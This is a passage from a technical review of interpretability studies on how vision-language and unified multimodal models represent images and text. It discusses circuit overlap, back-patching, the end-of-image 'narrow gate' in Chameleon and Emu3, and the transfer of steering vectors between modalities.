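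*Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) reports a similar split among the 1,152 attention heads of Qwen3-VL-8B. No head ranked in the top ten for both finding the relevant image in a long prompt and finding a number in text. But the three best heads for images ranked 118th, 67th and 66th for text, all within about the top tenth, so the two abilities seem to use overlapping groups of heads. The tasks also differed in other ways, including their format and how the researchers scored attention, which could explain some of the change in rank.

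### Moving late image states to earlier layers

All three models were usually more accurate on the text versions of the tasks. Gemma 3 counted correctly in 89.3% of text prompts and 73.4% of image prompts, although Pixtral counted better from images. Nikankin and colleagues looked for the cause of the gap at the data tokens, where the circuits differed most. For each image token, they found the most similar token in the matching text at the same layer. This similarity increased with depth, but by the layers where it was high, much of the image information needed to answer the question had already passed to the question tokens.

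The researchers therefore tried back-patching, which means running the model once, saving the image tokens' activations from a later layer, and inserting them at an earlier layer in a second run. For counting in Qwen2-VL, for example, they moved activations from around layer 20 to around layer 15. Accuracy on image prompts rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, which closed about 32% of the gap with text. The gains ranged from 0.3 points for factual recall in Qwen2-VL to 17.8 points for sentiment in Pixtral. On 3,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, the three models gained 3.2 to 4.6 points.

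Back-patching also gives the image tokens extra processing, which could help even if similarity to text does not matter. As a control, Nikankin and colleagues back-patched text tokens, which are already in textual form. The gain was smaller than for images in about 79% of cases. This supports their explanation, but images may benefit more from extra processing for other reasons. The reported gains also come from the best of many layer combinations, so they probably overstate the gain from a combination chosen in advance. Repeating the procedure usually made accuracy worse, perhaps because the activations became increasingly unlike those the model had learned to process.

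The GLM-5.2 results suggest that the late layers mainly change the form of the image's content. A probe could find an object in the projector's output, but the rest of the language model may use that content more easily once it is in the same form as text.

### How a common vector can come from separate components

A model can have a shared task vector and largely separate circuits because the residual stream is a sum of its components' outputs. Suppose that, for text examples, heads A and B each add 1 to a coordinate that stands for "name the capital". For image examples, head C adds 1.5 and head D adds 0.5. The coordinate is 2 in both cases, so later layers receive the same value regardless of which heads produced it. The circuits that write the task share no components, but a vector from either modality can replace the other, and every component that reads the coordinate serves both.

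The studies also found sharing and separation in similar places. Luo and colleagues took their vector from a token at the end of the prompt, and found that the image and text activations it summarised remained separate. Nikankin and colleagues found the least overlap at the images and the matching text, and the most at the final token. However, the studies used different models and tasks, and neither tested whether separate components write the same task vector. Nikankin and colleagues also gave the question in words for both modalities, so the model never had to infer the task from images.

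In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) traced how information gets from an image to the answer in Qwen3-VL-4B. They used pairs of images that had different answers to the same question, and copied activations from one run into the other at the image tokens, the question tokens or the last token.

For questions about how two objects are arranged, information moved from the image tokens to the question tokens in the middle layers, and from there to the last token. When the question tokens' activations were replaced at every layer, the answer followed the new activations for 91% of natural photographs, even though the image called for a different answer. When the task was to recognise an object, the answer after the same replacement followed the image in 97% of cases, so information had moved directly from the image tokens to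 the last token. Asking the model to choose from a list of answers made recognition rely more on the question tokens.

Information that passes through the question tokens leaves the image tokens before text-like states form there, so those states come too late to help. This fits the explanation for back-patching. Factual recall may have gained so little partly because it begins with recognising a person or landmark, and the last token can take information directly from late image states without patching.

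Salazar and colleagues also found that the model can get image information by another route when one is blocked. Blocking the last token's attention to the image barely changed accuracy, even for recognition. When they replaced a photograph with noise and restored only the question tokens' activations, the model still recognised the object in 82% of cases. Experiments that remove or limit components can therefore show what a model can do rather than what it normally does. Similarly, the text components that work for image prompts in the circuit swaps may normally be only a fallback.

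### Steering image understanding with text

If later layers process image and text content in the same way, directions found in a text-only model should also affect answers about images. Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, first tested this with a feature for "red" from a sparse autoencoder trained on Gemma 2 9B, a text-only model. They gave a plain yellow-orange image to PaliGemma 2 10B, a vision-language model built on Gemma 2, and added the feature to the image tokens at layer 20. As they increased the feature's strength, the model's most likely answer changed from yellow-orange to orange and then to red. The intermediate "orange" answer suggests that the edit shifted the represented colour, because simply favouring the word "red" would not make "orange" more likely first.

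They then tried to improve the models' accuracy, using vectors for broader concepts such as counting and spatial relations. Their most successful method, mean shift, takes the average activation of words that express the concept and subtracts the average activation of the other words in the same sentences. The researchers chose the layer and strength on 500 to 600 questions from CV-Bench, a test of visual understanding, and then measured accuracy on 150 others. For questions about spatial relations, the results with mean shift were:

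| Tokens steered | PaliGemma 2 3B | PaliGemma 2 10B | Idefics3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0% | 79.3% | 73.3% |
| Text | 83.3% | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Image | 78.7% | 78.7% | 76.7% |
| Both | 81.3% | 83.3% | 80.7% |

Steering the text tokens helped more than steering the image tokens in every model, so most of the improvement is not evidence that image tokens use the text direction. A vector for spatial relations may instead make the question's tokens take more of the relevant information from the image. The gains from steering image tokens alone are also small for a test of 150 questions, where 2.7 points equals four questions. Counting improved by at most 3.3 points.

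With the same layers and strengths, mean-shift vectors improved accuracy on five other datasets by 7.6 points on average, while the best prompt found on CV-Bench improved it by only 1.0 point. Counting accuracy in Idefics3 on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes, rose from 59.8% to 94.0%, and without this result the average gain from the vectors is under 6 points. Two of the other 14 results are slightly negative. Gan and colleagues found that a vector for attributes such as colour also improved answers about spatial relations, so the effects were not always specific to one concept.

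Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, distinguished the effect of a direction from whether a model uses that direction for images. In Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B and Ministral-3-8B, they computed vectors for six emotions from written stories and, separately, from pictures of faces and emotional scenes. Within each model, the text and image vectors for the same emotion had a cosine of only 0.15 to 0.31, or an angle of 72 to 81 degrees. These cosines are far above chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, but much too low for the vectors to share strictly the same direction.

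When the researchers added the text vectors to image tokens, these nevertheless steered the interpretation of faces about as well as the image vectors did. In Qwen3-VL, the image vectors raised the log-probability of the intended emotion by 4.96 and lowered that of the other emotions by 1.43 on average. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. Steering changed the model's judgement of the person's emotion in 47% of images but its judgement of gender in only 2%, so it had not simply disrupted the model's processing of the image.

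Xing and colleagues found that text and image vectors had similar effects, although only 31% of a text vector points in the image direction. If later layers responded only to that direction, the text vector should have had at most 31% of the effect. The later layers must therefore also respond to parts of the text vector that images hardly use. This matches the earlier example in which a text direction steered an image's activation although no image moved the activation that way.

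### A noun learned from pictures

In *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, Studdiford and Misra (2026) tested whether a model can learn something from images and use it in text. They added the singular and plural of an invented noun, "wug" and "wugs", to Qwen3-VL models with 2 and 4 billion parameters. Each word was a single new token, so the models could not use the plural's "s" as a clue.

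The researchers trained only the vectors for the two new tokens. In one condition, the model received pictures of one or two imaginary creatures with captions such as "Look at the wug" and "Look at the wugs". The captions for the two words were otherwise identical, so only the pictures indicated which word was plural. In the other condition, the model received only text, and the wording indicated which word was plural, as in "one wug" and "several wugs".

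They then tested whether the model preferred the correct verb in sentences without pictures, such as "The tiny wugs jump" over "The tiny wugs jumps". Many sentences had nouns of the opposite number before the verb, as in "The tiny wugs near the tree jump". After learning from pictures, the 2-billion-parameter model chose correctly 74.4% of the time, where chance is 50%. With two other kinds of training images, including plain pink blobs, accuracy was 67.4% and 69.5%. Accuracy was higher for real nouns than for the new ones in either condition.

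The new vectors also moved in the expected directions. Studdiford and Misra defined a direction for grammatical number as the difference between the average vector of 500 real singular nouns and that of their plurals. After training on pictures, the new singular's vector had moved 0.164 towards the singular nouns, and the new plural's had moved 0.118 towards the plurals. After training on text, the movements were 0.088 and 0.051.

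This happens partly because these models use the same vector for a word as input and as a possible output, so learning to predict "wugs" moves its vector towards the activations that precede it. If the vectors for such words move towards those of plural nouns, pictures of two creatures must have shifted the preceding activations in a direction that the model already used for plurals in text. This is good evidence that images and text share a direction for plurals, although the shift occurs at text tokens after the image.

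The researchers used real nouns to develop four methods for controlling verb agreement before they added the new nouns, and all four also worked on the new ones. They found no significant difference between nouns learned from pictures and nouns learned from text, so the same components seem to handle both. This shows that the model can apply an existing grammatical mechanism to number (singular or plural) learned from images. But both kinds of noun are ordinary text tokens by this stage, so the result does not show that the model processes the images themselves with components it uses for text.

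### What the text model contributes

Much of the sharing in adapter models may come from the original language model. Luo and colleagues compared task vectors from LLaVA-1.5 and Idefics2 with vectors from the text-only models they were built from, Vicuna and Mistral, using the same text examples. The average cosine similarity was 0.95 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.89 for Idefics2, compared with 0.58 for mismatched vectors. Patching the text-only models' vectors into image queries gave accuracies of 0.37 and 0.52, slightly higher than the 0.32 and 0.51 from the vision-language models' own vectors. A representation learned entirely from text can control what the later model does with an image.

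*Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) found that, of the 6,312 neurons active on reasoning problems in either Qwen2.5-VL-7B or the corresponding text-only mathematics model, 74.5% were active in both. This suggests that a language model still uses many of its original neurons after image input is added. The figure is not comparable with the 18% overlap between text and image circuits, because it counts active neurons in two related models, while the circuits contain the components that matter most for two modalities in one model.

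These models can provide only limited evidence about the shared space hypothesis because they inherit structure from a language model trained on text. When the language model is frozen, every direction and component after the projector comes from that training. Any sharing there means that the projector has learned to put images into a form the language model can already use. It doesn't show that training on both modalities leads a network to build a common space. Fine-tuning the language model makes it harder to tell where the sharing comes from, but the similar task vectors suggest that much of it is still inherited.

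However, inheritance does not explain everything. Task vectors from text also worked on images in Mantis-Fuyu, which Luo and colleagues describe as trained on both modalities from scratch, without a separate vision encoder. The separation between circuits is also not just a result of adding images to a finished language model. Gemma 3's language model used almost entirely different components to process an image and the matching text, although, according to Nikankin and colleagues, it received images from the start of its training.

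## Models trained from scratch on images and text

Unlike adapter models, which inherit much of their structure from text, models trained on images and text from the beginning seem the most likely to build a shared space. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes this design as mapping all modalities into "a single, shared embedding space from the outset". But Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrow Gate*, studied two such models and found that images and text stayed in separate regions at every layer, and that most information about an image reached the text through one token.

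### Images as codes

Serra and colleagues call a model native if it can generate both images and text and its developers trained it on both from scratch, without a pretrained language model or a vision encoder already aligned with text. Chameleon and Emu3 meet this definition. Both use a VQ-GAN, a network that compresses an image into codes from a fixed list and can rebuild the image from them. As in Apertus 1.5, an image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens in Chameleon, which learns to predict the next token of a mixed sequence $s$, whichever modality that token belongs to:

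$$L = -\sum_t \log p(s_t \mid s_{<t})$$

In LLaVA and Pixtral, the sum covers only the text tokens. Janus and VILA-U predict both kinds of token, as Chameleon does, but their developers built them on language models already trained on text:

| Model | Language model | Image input | Learns to predict image tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon 7B and 34B | Trained from scratch | VQ-GAN codes | Yes |
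| Emu3 8B | Trained from scratch | VQ-GAN codes | Yes |
| VILA-U 7B | Llama-2 | Codes made from text-aligned features | Yes |
| Janus 1.3B | DeepSeek-LLM | SigLIP features | Yes |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | Qwen2 | SigLIP features | No |
| Pixtral 12B | Mistral Nemo | Features from its own vision transformer | No |

Emu3's developers released separate versions for generating images and for interpreting them. Serra and colleagues fine-tuned the generating version to do both, so their Emu3 results come from a modified model.

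### Two regions in one residual stream

Serra and colleagues measured the cosine between image-token and text-token activations at each layer, using 10,000 captioned photographs from the Flickr30k dataset. In both sizes of Chameleon, the median cosine stayed below 0.10 at every layer (an angle of more than 84 degrees). In Emu3, the median started near 0.2 and fell to zero in the last layers. In LLaVA, it also started near 0.2 but rose to 0.5, and the other three adapted models followed the same trend.

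The researchers also grouped nearby activations into clusters and checked which modalities each cluster contained. Their homogeneity score is 1 if every cluster holds a single modality and 0 if every cluster has the same mix of modalities. Chameleon and Emu3 scored 1 at every layer, while LLaVA's score fell from almost 1 to about 0.6.

LLaVA's homogeneity of 0.6 still indicates a lot of separation between images and text. If the two modalities contribute equal numbers of activations, clusters that are each 92% one modality would give this score. The contrast is between models with no mixing and models with some mixing in their late layers.

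### One token between image and text

In all six designs, a special token marks the end of the image. It comes after the image tokens, so it can collect information from all of them through attention. The text tokens that follow can then attend to this token, the image tokens, or both.

Serra and colleagues first measured how the text's attention to the image was distributed, using 10,000 photographs of animals, each followed by "This animal is a". In Chameleon-7B, the end-of-image token received 40% to 50% of this attention between layers 2 and 6. In Emu3, it received more than 30% to 40% after layer 10. In LLaVA, it never received more than about 20%.

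The amount of attention a token receives does not reliably show how much information it carries about the image. In Chameleon-7B's middle and late layers, the last image token received even more attention, between 66% and 86%, but its activations contained almost no information about the animal in the photograph. The researchers measured this by taking each activation's 30 nearest neighbours and calculating the share that came from photographs of the same kind of animal. This share was near zero for the last image token, but for the end-of-image token it rose above 0.4 in Chameleon-7B and above 0.25 in Emu3. The ordinary image tokens carried this information in the early layers and gradually lost it after layer 10. In LLaVA, by contrast, the share was above 0.4 for the ordinary image tokens and below 0.1 for the end-of-image token in later layers.

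The causal test was to block attention. Serra and colleagues set the attention from text tokens to the end-of-image token to zero in every head, and in a separate run did the same for all the other image tokens. They used 2,000 examples from each of three datasets. The VQAv2 scores measure correct answers, and the caption scores measure agreement with captions written by people:

| Model | What text tokens cannot attend to | VQAv2 | MS-COCO captions | Flickr30k captions |
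|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | Nothing blocked | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| | End-of-image token | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| | All other image tokens | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Emu3 | Nothing blocked | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| | End-of-image token | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| | All other image tokens | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| LLaVA | Nothing blocked | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| | End-of-image token | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
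| | All other image tokens | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

In Chameleon-7B, blocking one token reduced performance more than blocking the other thousand. With that token blocked, the model still scored 0.25 on VQAv2, but it may have made little or no use of the image, since a model can guess many answers from the question alone. Pixtral and VILA-U still scored 0.37 and 0.39 on VQAv2 with their image tokens blocked, although their captions were worthless.

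"Narrow gate" describes Chameleon-34B best. Blocking the end-of-image token cut its Flickr30k score from 0.41 to 0.01, while blocking the last image token only reduced it to 0.39. In Chameleon-7B, the last image token is a second channel. Blocking it alone lowered the Flickr30k score from 0.34 to 0.20, which was most of the loss caused by blocking all the ordinary image tokens. That token evidently matters for captions, even though it carries little information about the kind of animal. Serra and colleagues write that blocking the end-of-image token always hurts native models more than blocking the other image tokens, but the reverse was true of Emu3 on VQAv2.

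### Replacing the animal

If the end-of-image token carries the animal's identity, replacing its activation should change the animal the model names. Serra and colleagues sorted 20 kinds of animal into pairs, such as flamingos and great grey owls, and used 100 photographs of each kind. They saved the end-of-image activation from a photograph of one animal and inserted it at the same layer while the model processed a photograph of the other. All the image tokens still came from the second photograph.

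At the best layers, the inserted animal became more probable than the pictured one in about 90% of cases for Chameleon and 75% for Emu3. The whole distribution over next words also shifted toward the one produced by the inserted animal's own photograph. The overlap between the two distributions, where 1 means identical, reached 0.86 in Chameleon and 0.70 in Emu3. The patch had no measurable effect in LLaVA, as expected if information reaches the text from the image tokens.

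Both activations in this experiment came from images, so the patch does not test whether the token represents a flamingo the same way the word "flamingo" does. A stricter test would take the replacement activation from a written description. Serra and colleagues also studied only the step from image to text, not how information travels when Chameleon or Emu3 generates an image from a caption.

### How Chameleon can be both separated and aligned

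This separation seems to conflict with the finding of Wu and colleagues that Chameleon-7B places photographs closer to their own captions than to other captions, by a cosine of about 0.04. A small example shows how both results can hold. Suppose the first two coordinates mark text and images, and the other two stand for dogs and cars:

| | Text | Image | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word "dog" | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
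| Word "car" | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Photograph of a dog | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Photograph of a car | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 |

The word "dog" has a cosine of 1/26, or 0.04, with the photograph of the dog and zero with the photograph of the car. This is relative alignment, because the matching pair is more similar than the mismatched one, although all the text is nearly orthogonal to all the images. The two words have a cosine of 0.96 with each other, so a clustering method would group them together and put the photographs elsewhere. Chameleon has relative alignment without a common region for text and images.

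The measurements on Chameleon do not establish that going from dog to car changes the activation in the same way for words and photographs, as it does in this example. A cosine of 0.04 could also come from stronger dog and car components that point in only partly similar directions. Wu and colleagues also found no significant match between individual image patches and the names of the objects in them.

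The best evidence for common directions in Chameleon is the colour edit made with English words. The new colour could reach the text by two routes. If the edit begins in an early layer, the end-of-image token (the "narrow gate") can still collect the new colour and pass it on. If the edit begins after that token has collected most of its information, the text has to get the colour directly from the image positions. Comparing the edit's success at different starting layers, with the end-of-image token blocked and unblocked, would distinguish the two routes.

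### Three possible causes

Serra and colleagues suggest that three factors together produce the gap and the gate. First, training a model to generate both images and text encourages separation between the two, because the model must predict image codes in one case and words in the other. Second, a model trained from scratch has no existing text space for images to fit into. Third, VQ-GAN codes describe local appearance, so they are further from words than features from an encoder trained on captions would be.

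Their six designs can't separate these factors. VILA-U learns to predict image tokens but has no gate, so learning to predict them is not enough to produce one. Janus is a weaker counterexample because it uses separate pathways to interpret and generate images. The other two factors always occur together in these designs, since both models trained from scratch use VQ-GAN codes and none of the adapted models does.

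In *Gestalt*, Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) plotted image and text activations at layer 24 of three newer models. Lumina-DiMOO and the Gestalt model both start from LLaDA, a language model that fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. Both represent images as codes and can generate images. Images and text were clearly separate in Lumina-DiMOO, so separation can occur without training from scratch. They were interleaved in the Gestalt model, so using image codes and generating images do not always lead to separation. The third model, a distilled 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.8, comes from a family trained on both modalities from scratch. Its images and text partly overlapped, though much of the text remained separate.

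Gestalt's developers deliberately restricted contact between the modalities in its first four layers, where images and text go through different feed-forward networks and can exchange information only through 32 extra tokens. Later layers allow full attention between all tokens, and images and text still came to occupy a common region there despite this designed narrow gate. But the plots show only one layer and were made by the developers of the model that looks best in them, and the three models differ in many other ways.

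Models suited to a better test of training history may already exist. *More Than Seeing* (2026) reports that native pretraining now often feeds images in as continuous patches and computes the loss only on text tokens. Models trained this way have only one of the three factors, training from scratch. If blocking their end-of-image token also ruined their captions, training history would be enough to explain the gate. If not, the image codes or the objective would be the more likely cause.

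Whatever causes the gate, fine-tuning can remove it quickly. Serra and colleagues fine-tuned Chameleon-7B and Emu3 on 15,000 examples while preventing text tokens from attending to the end-of-image token. The models' scores with that token blocked rose close to their normal scores, which stayed roughly constant. Fine-tuning on the same examples without the block left the models dependent on the token. Both runs had the same image tokenizer and original training, so the three factors may explain why training produces a gate, but they do not make one necessary. The researchers measured only performance in this experiment, so it is unclear whether the representations of images and text also moved closer together.

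### Alignment and components in newer models

Sharing more of the architecture does not reliably bring closer alignment. In *TorchUMM*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three models each produce a text answer and an image for the same prompt, then fed both back into the model. They calculated the difference in cosine similarity between matched and mismatched pairs, as Wu and colleagues did. OmniGen2, which they consider the least unified by design, had the largest difference in the final layer (0.126), followed by Show-o2 (0.030) and MMaDA (0.019).

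However, each model was tested on its own output. MMaDA scored 4.4 on the benchmark that supplied the prompts, and OmniGen2 scored 25.8, so MMaDA's images and answers may not have matched. That explanation is less plausible for Show-o2, whose two versions scored 22.1 and 29.1. The researchers call for studies that hold the data, tokenizer and training recipe fixed and vary only how the model combines the modalities.

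Zhu and Wu (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Fusion Pathways in MLLMs*, argue that native models start combining images and text earlier than adapter models do. Their looser definition of "native" does not require a model to generate images. When they added noise to layers 0 to 7, accuracy on a general test of visual questions fell by 21 to 24 points in three native models and by 9 to 13 points in three adapter models. With noise in layers 16 to 32, it fell by 11 to 14 points in the native models and by 18 to 20 in the adapter models. This fits their account, but a model without a pretrained vision encoder must also do its basic visual processing in the early layers, so noise there would be especially harmful even if images and text had not yet begun to mix.

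Joint training on images and text can produce both shared and separate components. In *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), each layer contains many alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, and the model learns which to use for each token. Nobody assigned experts to modalities, but some came to process mainly text, some mainly images, and others both. Text experts dominated the early layers, while later layers had progressively more image and mixed experts.

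Training on images can also change how a model handles text. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) compared models trained on 250 billion text tokens with models that also received up to 75 billion multimodal tokens. Average accuracy on 16 text benchmarks was about the same, but the multimodal models did consistently better on a separate set of text-only questions, and their advantage grew with model size. The study attributes this to spatial and relational structure learned from images. If the multimodal data included captions, some of the benefit could instead have come from reading more descriptions of visible things. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) tested the effect of multimodal training more directly, by removing a vision-language direction from a model's activations during text-only reasoning. It reports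 that such reasoning uses representations that vision-language training had introduced or strengthened.

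## Steering vectors moved between text and image generation

In the vision-language models described above, a vector taken from text could change only what the model wrote about an image. In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) added such vectors to the tokens from which a model generates an image. They also did the reverse, adding image-derived vectors to text the model was writing. These experiments test for directions common to text and images by their effects on the output. When the output is an image, a vector cannot work just by making a word more likely, because the model is generating image codes.

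### Three models that generate both

Many systems write with a language model and draw with a separate diffusion model, which turns noise into an image step by step. The two do not share coordinates, so a direction from one has no particular meaning in the other. Zeng and colleagues therefore needed unified multimodal models in which the same layers generate text and image tokens. Even then, transfer is not guaranteed, as the Othello model with scrambled codes showed. They first considered Chameleon, but its image-generating components were not public, so they used three other models:

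| | UniAR | Emu3.5 | Liquid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 8 billion | 34 billion | 7 billion |
| Shared layers | 36 | 64 | 28 |
| Language model it started from | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3 | Gemma 7B |
| Image tokens | Strings of 64 bits | 131,072 codes | 8,192 codes |

The main difference is what the image tokens represent. Peng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Multimodal Autoregressive Modeling with Shared Context-Visual Tokenizer is Key to Unification*, built UniAR's tokens from the features of SigLIP 2, which learned from captions. They trained the tokenizer on understanding images, not on reconstructing them. UniAR also has four layers that it uses only for generating images, after the 36 shared layers that Zeng and colleagues steered. *Emu3.5* (2025) describes a tokenizer that learned mainly to reconstruct images, with some training to match SigLIP's features. Wu, Jiang and colleagues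 (2024), in *Liquid*, added Chameleon's image codes, which were also learned by reconstructing images, to Gemma's vocabulary without changing the rest of the architecture.

As with adapter models, some of the directions that work on images may come from the original language models.

### Making a vector and measuring its effect

Zeng and colleagues studied eight concepts, each with opposite poles. Four were emotion (sad or happy), age (young or old), cleanness (clean or dirty) and chaos (peaceful or chaotic). The other four were visual: size, depth (far or near), left-right position and colour (blue or red).

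For each concept, they made 100 pairs of short texts that differed only in the last word, such as "a chef is sad" and "a chef is happy". They also made 100 pairs of images by generating a picture and having an image editor change it towards each pole, for example by altering only a person's expression. They ran each pair through the model and took the activation of the last token for text, or the average over all image tokens for images. The steering vector at layer $\ell$ is the average difference:

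$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\left(h^{+}_{i,\ell} - h^{-}_{i,\ell}\right)$$

Here $h^+$ and $h^-$ are the activations for the two poles. They rescaled this vector to length 1, multiplied it by a strength $\alpha$, and added it to every token the model generated. For text, they also added it to the words in the prompt that named the subject. They added text vectors to image tokens, and image vectors to text tokens, without adjusting them. They steered one block of four neighbouring layers at a time (eight in Emu3.5), located about a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the model.

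Each concept had 20 neutral prompts. The model either drew a described scene, such as a person with a neutral expression in front of a brick wall, or wrote a text about a day in the city that had to include the same subject. Gemini 3.7 Flash then compared the steered output with an unsteered one, both unlabeled, and judged which showed more of a given pole of the concept. An answer that neither clearly did counted as a failure.

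The share of correct judgements at each strength gives a curve, and the area under the curve (AUC) is roughly its average height, from 0 to 1. Recovery compares the AUC of the transferred vector with that of a vector from the same modality as the output:

$$\text{recovery on images} = \frac{\text{AUC}(\text{text vector on images})}{\text{AUC}(\text{image vector on images})}$$

Recovery on text is the AUC of image vectors divided by the AUC of text vectors. In one test covering six concepts, image vectors had an average AUC of 0.47 and text vectors 0.56, so recovery was 0.84. In the same test, a text vector mixed equally with a random direction had an AUC of 0.50, which is 0.89 of the text vectors' AUC. Such a mixture points about 45 degrees away from the original text vector, so high recovery does not require two vectors to have nearly the same direction.

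Recovery also compares vectors at unequal strengths, because each kind of steering had its own range of $\alpha$, ending just past the point where the outputs broke down. In image generation, the range for text vectors was 1.5 times as wide as the range for image vectors in UniAR, and about three times as wide in the other two models.

To check the judge, Zeng and colleagues had three people review each of 320 pairs of outputs. The judge agreed with the reviewers' majority answer at a Cohen's κ of 0.62, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If all three possible answers were equally common, they would have agreed on about 75% of pairs. That is good enough to detect large effects, but small differences between recovery scores mean little, especially with only 20 prompts per concept.

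### Transfer in both directions

In UniAR's middle layers, the transferred vectors recovered 84% of the effect on images and 74% of the effect on text. The average for images includes left-right, where recovery was only 7%, while the average for text excludes it because even text vectors barely changed it. Over the other seven concepts, recovery on images was 95%.

| | Layers | UniAR | Emu3.5 | Liquid |
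|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text vectors on images | Early | 0.82 | 1.15 | 1.07 |
| | Middle | 0.84 | 1.23 | 1.29 |
| | Late | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.24 |
| Image vectors on text | Early | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| | Middle | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| | Late | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.91 |

Emu3.5 and Liquid have recovery scores above 1 mainly because image vectors work badly in those two models. In the middle layers, image vectors had an average AUC on images of 0.83 in UniAR, 0.44 in Emu3.5 and 0.43 in Liquid. Multiplying these by the recovery scores gives the text vectors a rough AUC of 0.70 in UniAR, 0.54 in Emu3.5 and 0.55 in Liquid. So text vectors probably had the largest effect on images in UniAR, even though its recovery score on images was the lowest.

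A second measure supports this. Zeng and colleagues compared each steered image with versions of the unsteered image that an editor had changed towards each pole. On a scale from 0 to 100, steering moved images from Emu3.5 and Liquid by only a few points, and images from UniAR further.

The high average for image vectors in Emu3.5's late layers is also misleading because it depends on two large ratios, 1.59 for emotion and 1.81 for colour. The median over the seven concepts is only 0.61. Liquid's late layers give more consistent evidence, with recovery above 1 for four of the seven concepts.

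Average recovery over all models and layers was 0.95 in both directions for emotion. For size it was 1.12 on images but only 0.32 on text, and for age it was 1.45 and 0.60. Left-right position hardly transferred, with 0.08 on images and 0.01 on text. The method may be partly responsible, because averaging over all the image tokens discards much of the information about where an object is, and adding one vector to every token does not specify which side the object should be on. But image vectors had a moderate effect on left-right position in UniAR's images, so UniAR has a direction for it that the text vectors did not capture.

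Text vectors worked best on images in the middle layers of all three models, though in UniAR the early layers were almost as good. This fits a finding in *Uni-X* (Hao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) that training one transformer on both images and text produces conflicting weight updates, mainly in the early and late layers. The finding does not explain why image vectors worked best on text in UniAR's early layers and in the late layers of the other two models.

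Text vectors may have an advantage on images because these models learn to generate images from captions. To do this, a model has to bring information from the caption to the image tokens and turn it into image codes. Later layers may therefore have learned to respond to text directions at those tokens, even if the model represents finished images differently. Zeng and colleagues did not test this. One could test it by checking whether a caption containing "happy" moves the image tokens' activations along the text direction for happiness before any of the face has been generated.

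### Separate regions, partly similar directions

Zeng and colleagues tested whether the transfer worked because images and text share a region, with happy images close to happy sentences, or because they have similar directions in separate regions. The measurements clearly favour separate regions. In UniAR's middle layers, the average happy image was 53 times closer to the average sad image than to the average happy sentence. For the other concepts, the ratio ranged from 7 to 40. But the sad-to-happy directions in images and text had a cosine of 0.47 (an angle of 62 degrees), while two random directions in UniAR would usually have a cosine within 0.03 of zero.

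This separation is hard to see in the raw activations. In UniAR's middle layers, the cosine similarity between a random image token and a random text token averaged 0.65, far above the values below 0.10 that Serra and colleagues measured in Chameleon. But two tokens from the same modality had a cosine of about 0.75, so most of the similarity came from a component that nearly all activations share. After Zeng and colleagues rescaled the activations and subtracted the midpoint between the two modalities, the average cosine between image and text tokens fell to −0.17. Subtracting the midpoint does not change the steering vectors, because each is a difference between activations from the same modality.

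The cosines and recovery scores for UniAR's middle layers show how loosely the two are related:

| Concept | Cosine between text and image vectors | Recovery on images | Recovery on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Emotion | 0.47 | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| Age | 0.31 | 1.29 | 0.74 |
| Cleanness | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Chaos | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Depth | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Size | −0.02 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
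| Left-right | −0.02 | 0.07 | not measurable |

For emotion, the partly shared direction could account for much of the transfer. At the highest strength, the text vector moves an image token by 15 units, of which 15 × 0.47 ≈ 7 lie along the image direction, while the image vector moves it by at most 10. For depth, only 15 × 0.03 = 0.45 units of the text vector lie along the image direction, but the text vector still recovers 85% of the effect, so the model must respond to some other part of the vector.

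Depth thus transfers without a strictly common direction, much as emotions did in the experiments by Xing and colleagues. The same can happen within text. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), a vector made from one set of questions also worked on another set, although the vectors from the two sets were not aligned. The result for size is less certain because the second measure of steering, which compares images directly, did not detect the text vector's effect in UniAR.

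Over seven concepts, three groups of layers and three models, the rank correlation between cosine and average recovery was 0.38, a moderate relationship that depends on the model and the direction of transfer. In UniAR, the correlation was 0.76 for text vectors on images but 0.17 for image vectors on text. In Liquid, the figures were −0.12 and 0.69, and in Emu3.5 they were −0.27 and 0.47. Zeng and colleagues point out that the higher correlation always appears where steering within the output modality works best, which makes the recovery ratio more reliable. The 63 points in the overall correlation come from the same few concepts at different depths, so they are not independent, and the result is less certain than the reported p < 0.01 suggests.

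In Emu3.5, the cosine similarity between text and image vectors never exceeded 0.24 and was close to zero for every concept except colour. The text vectors still steered images for most concepts, which suggests that steering can transfer without similar directions.

### Formality, French and blurred pictures

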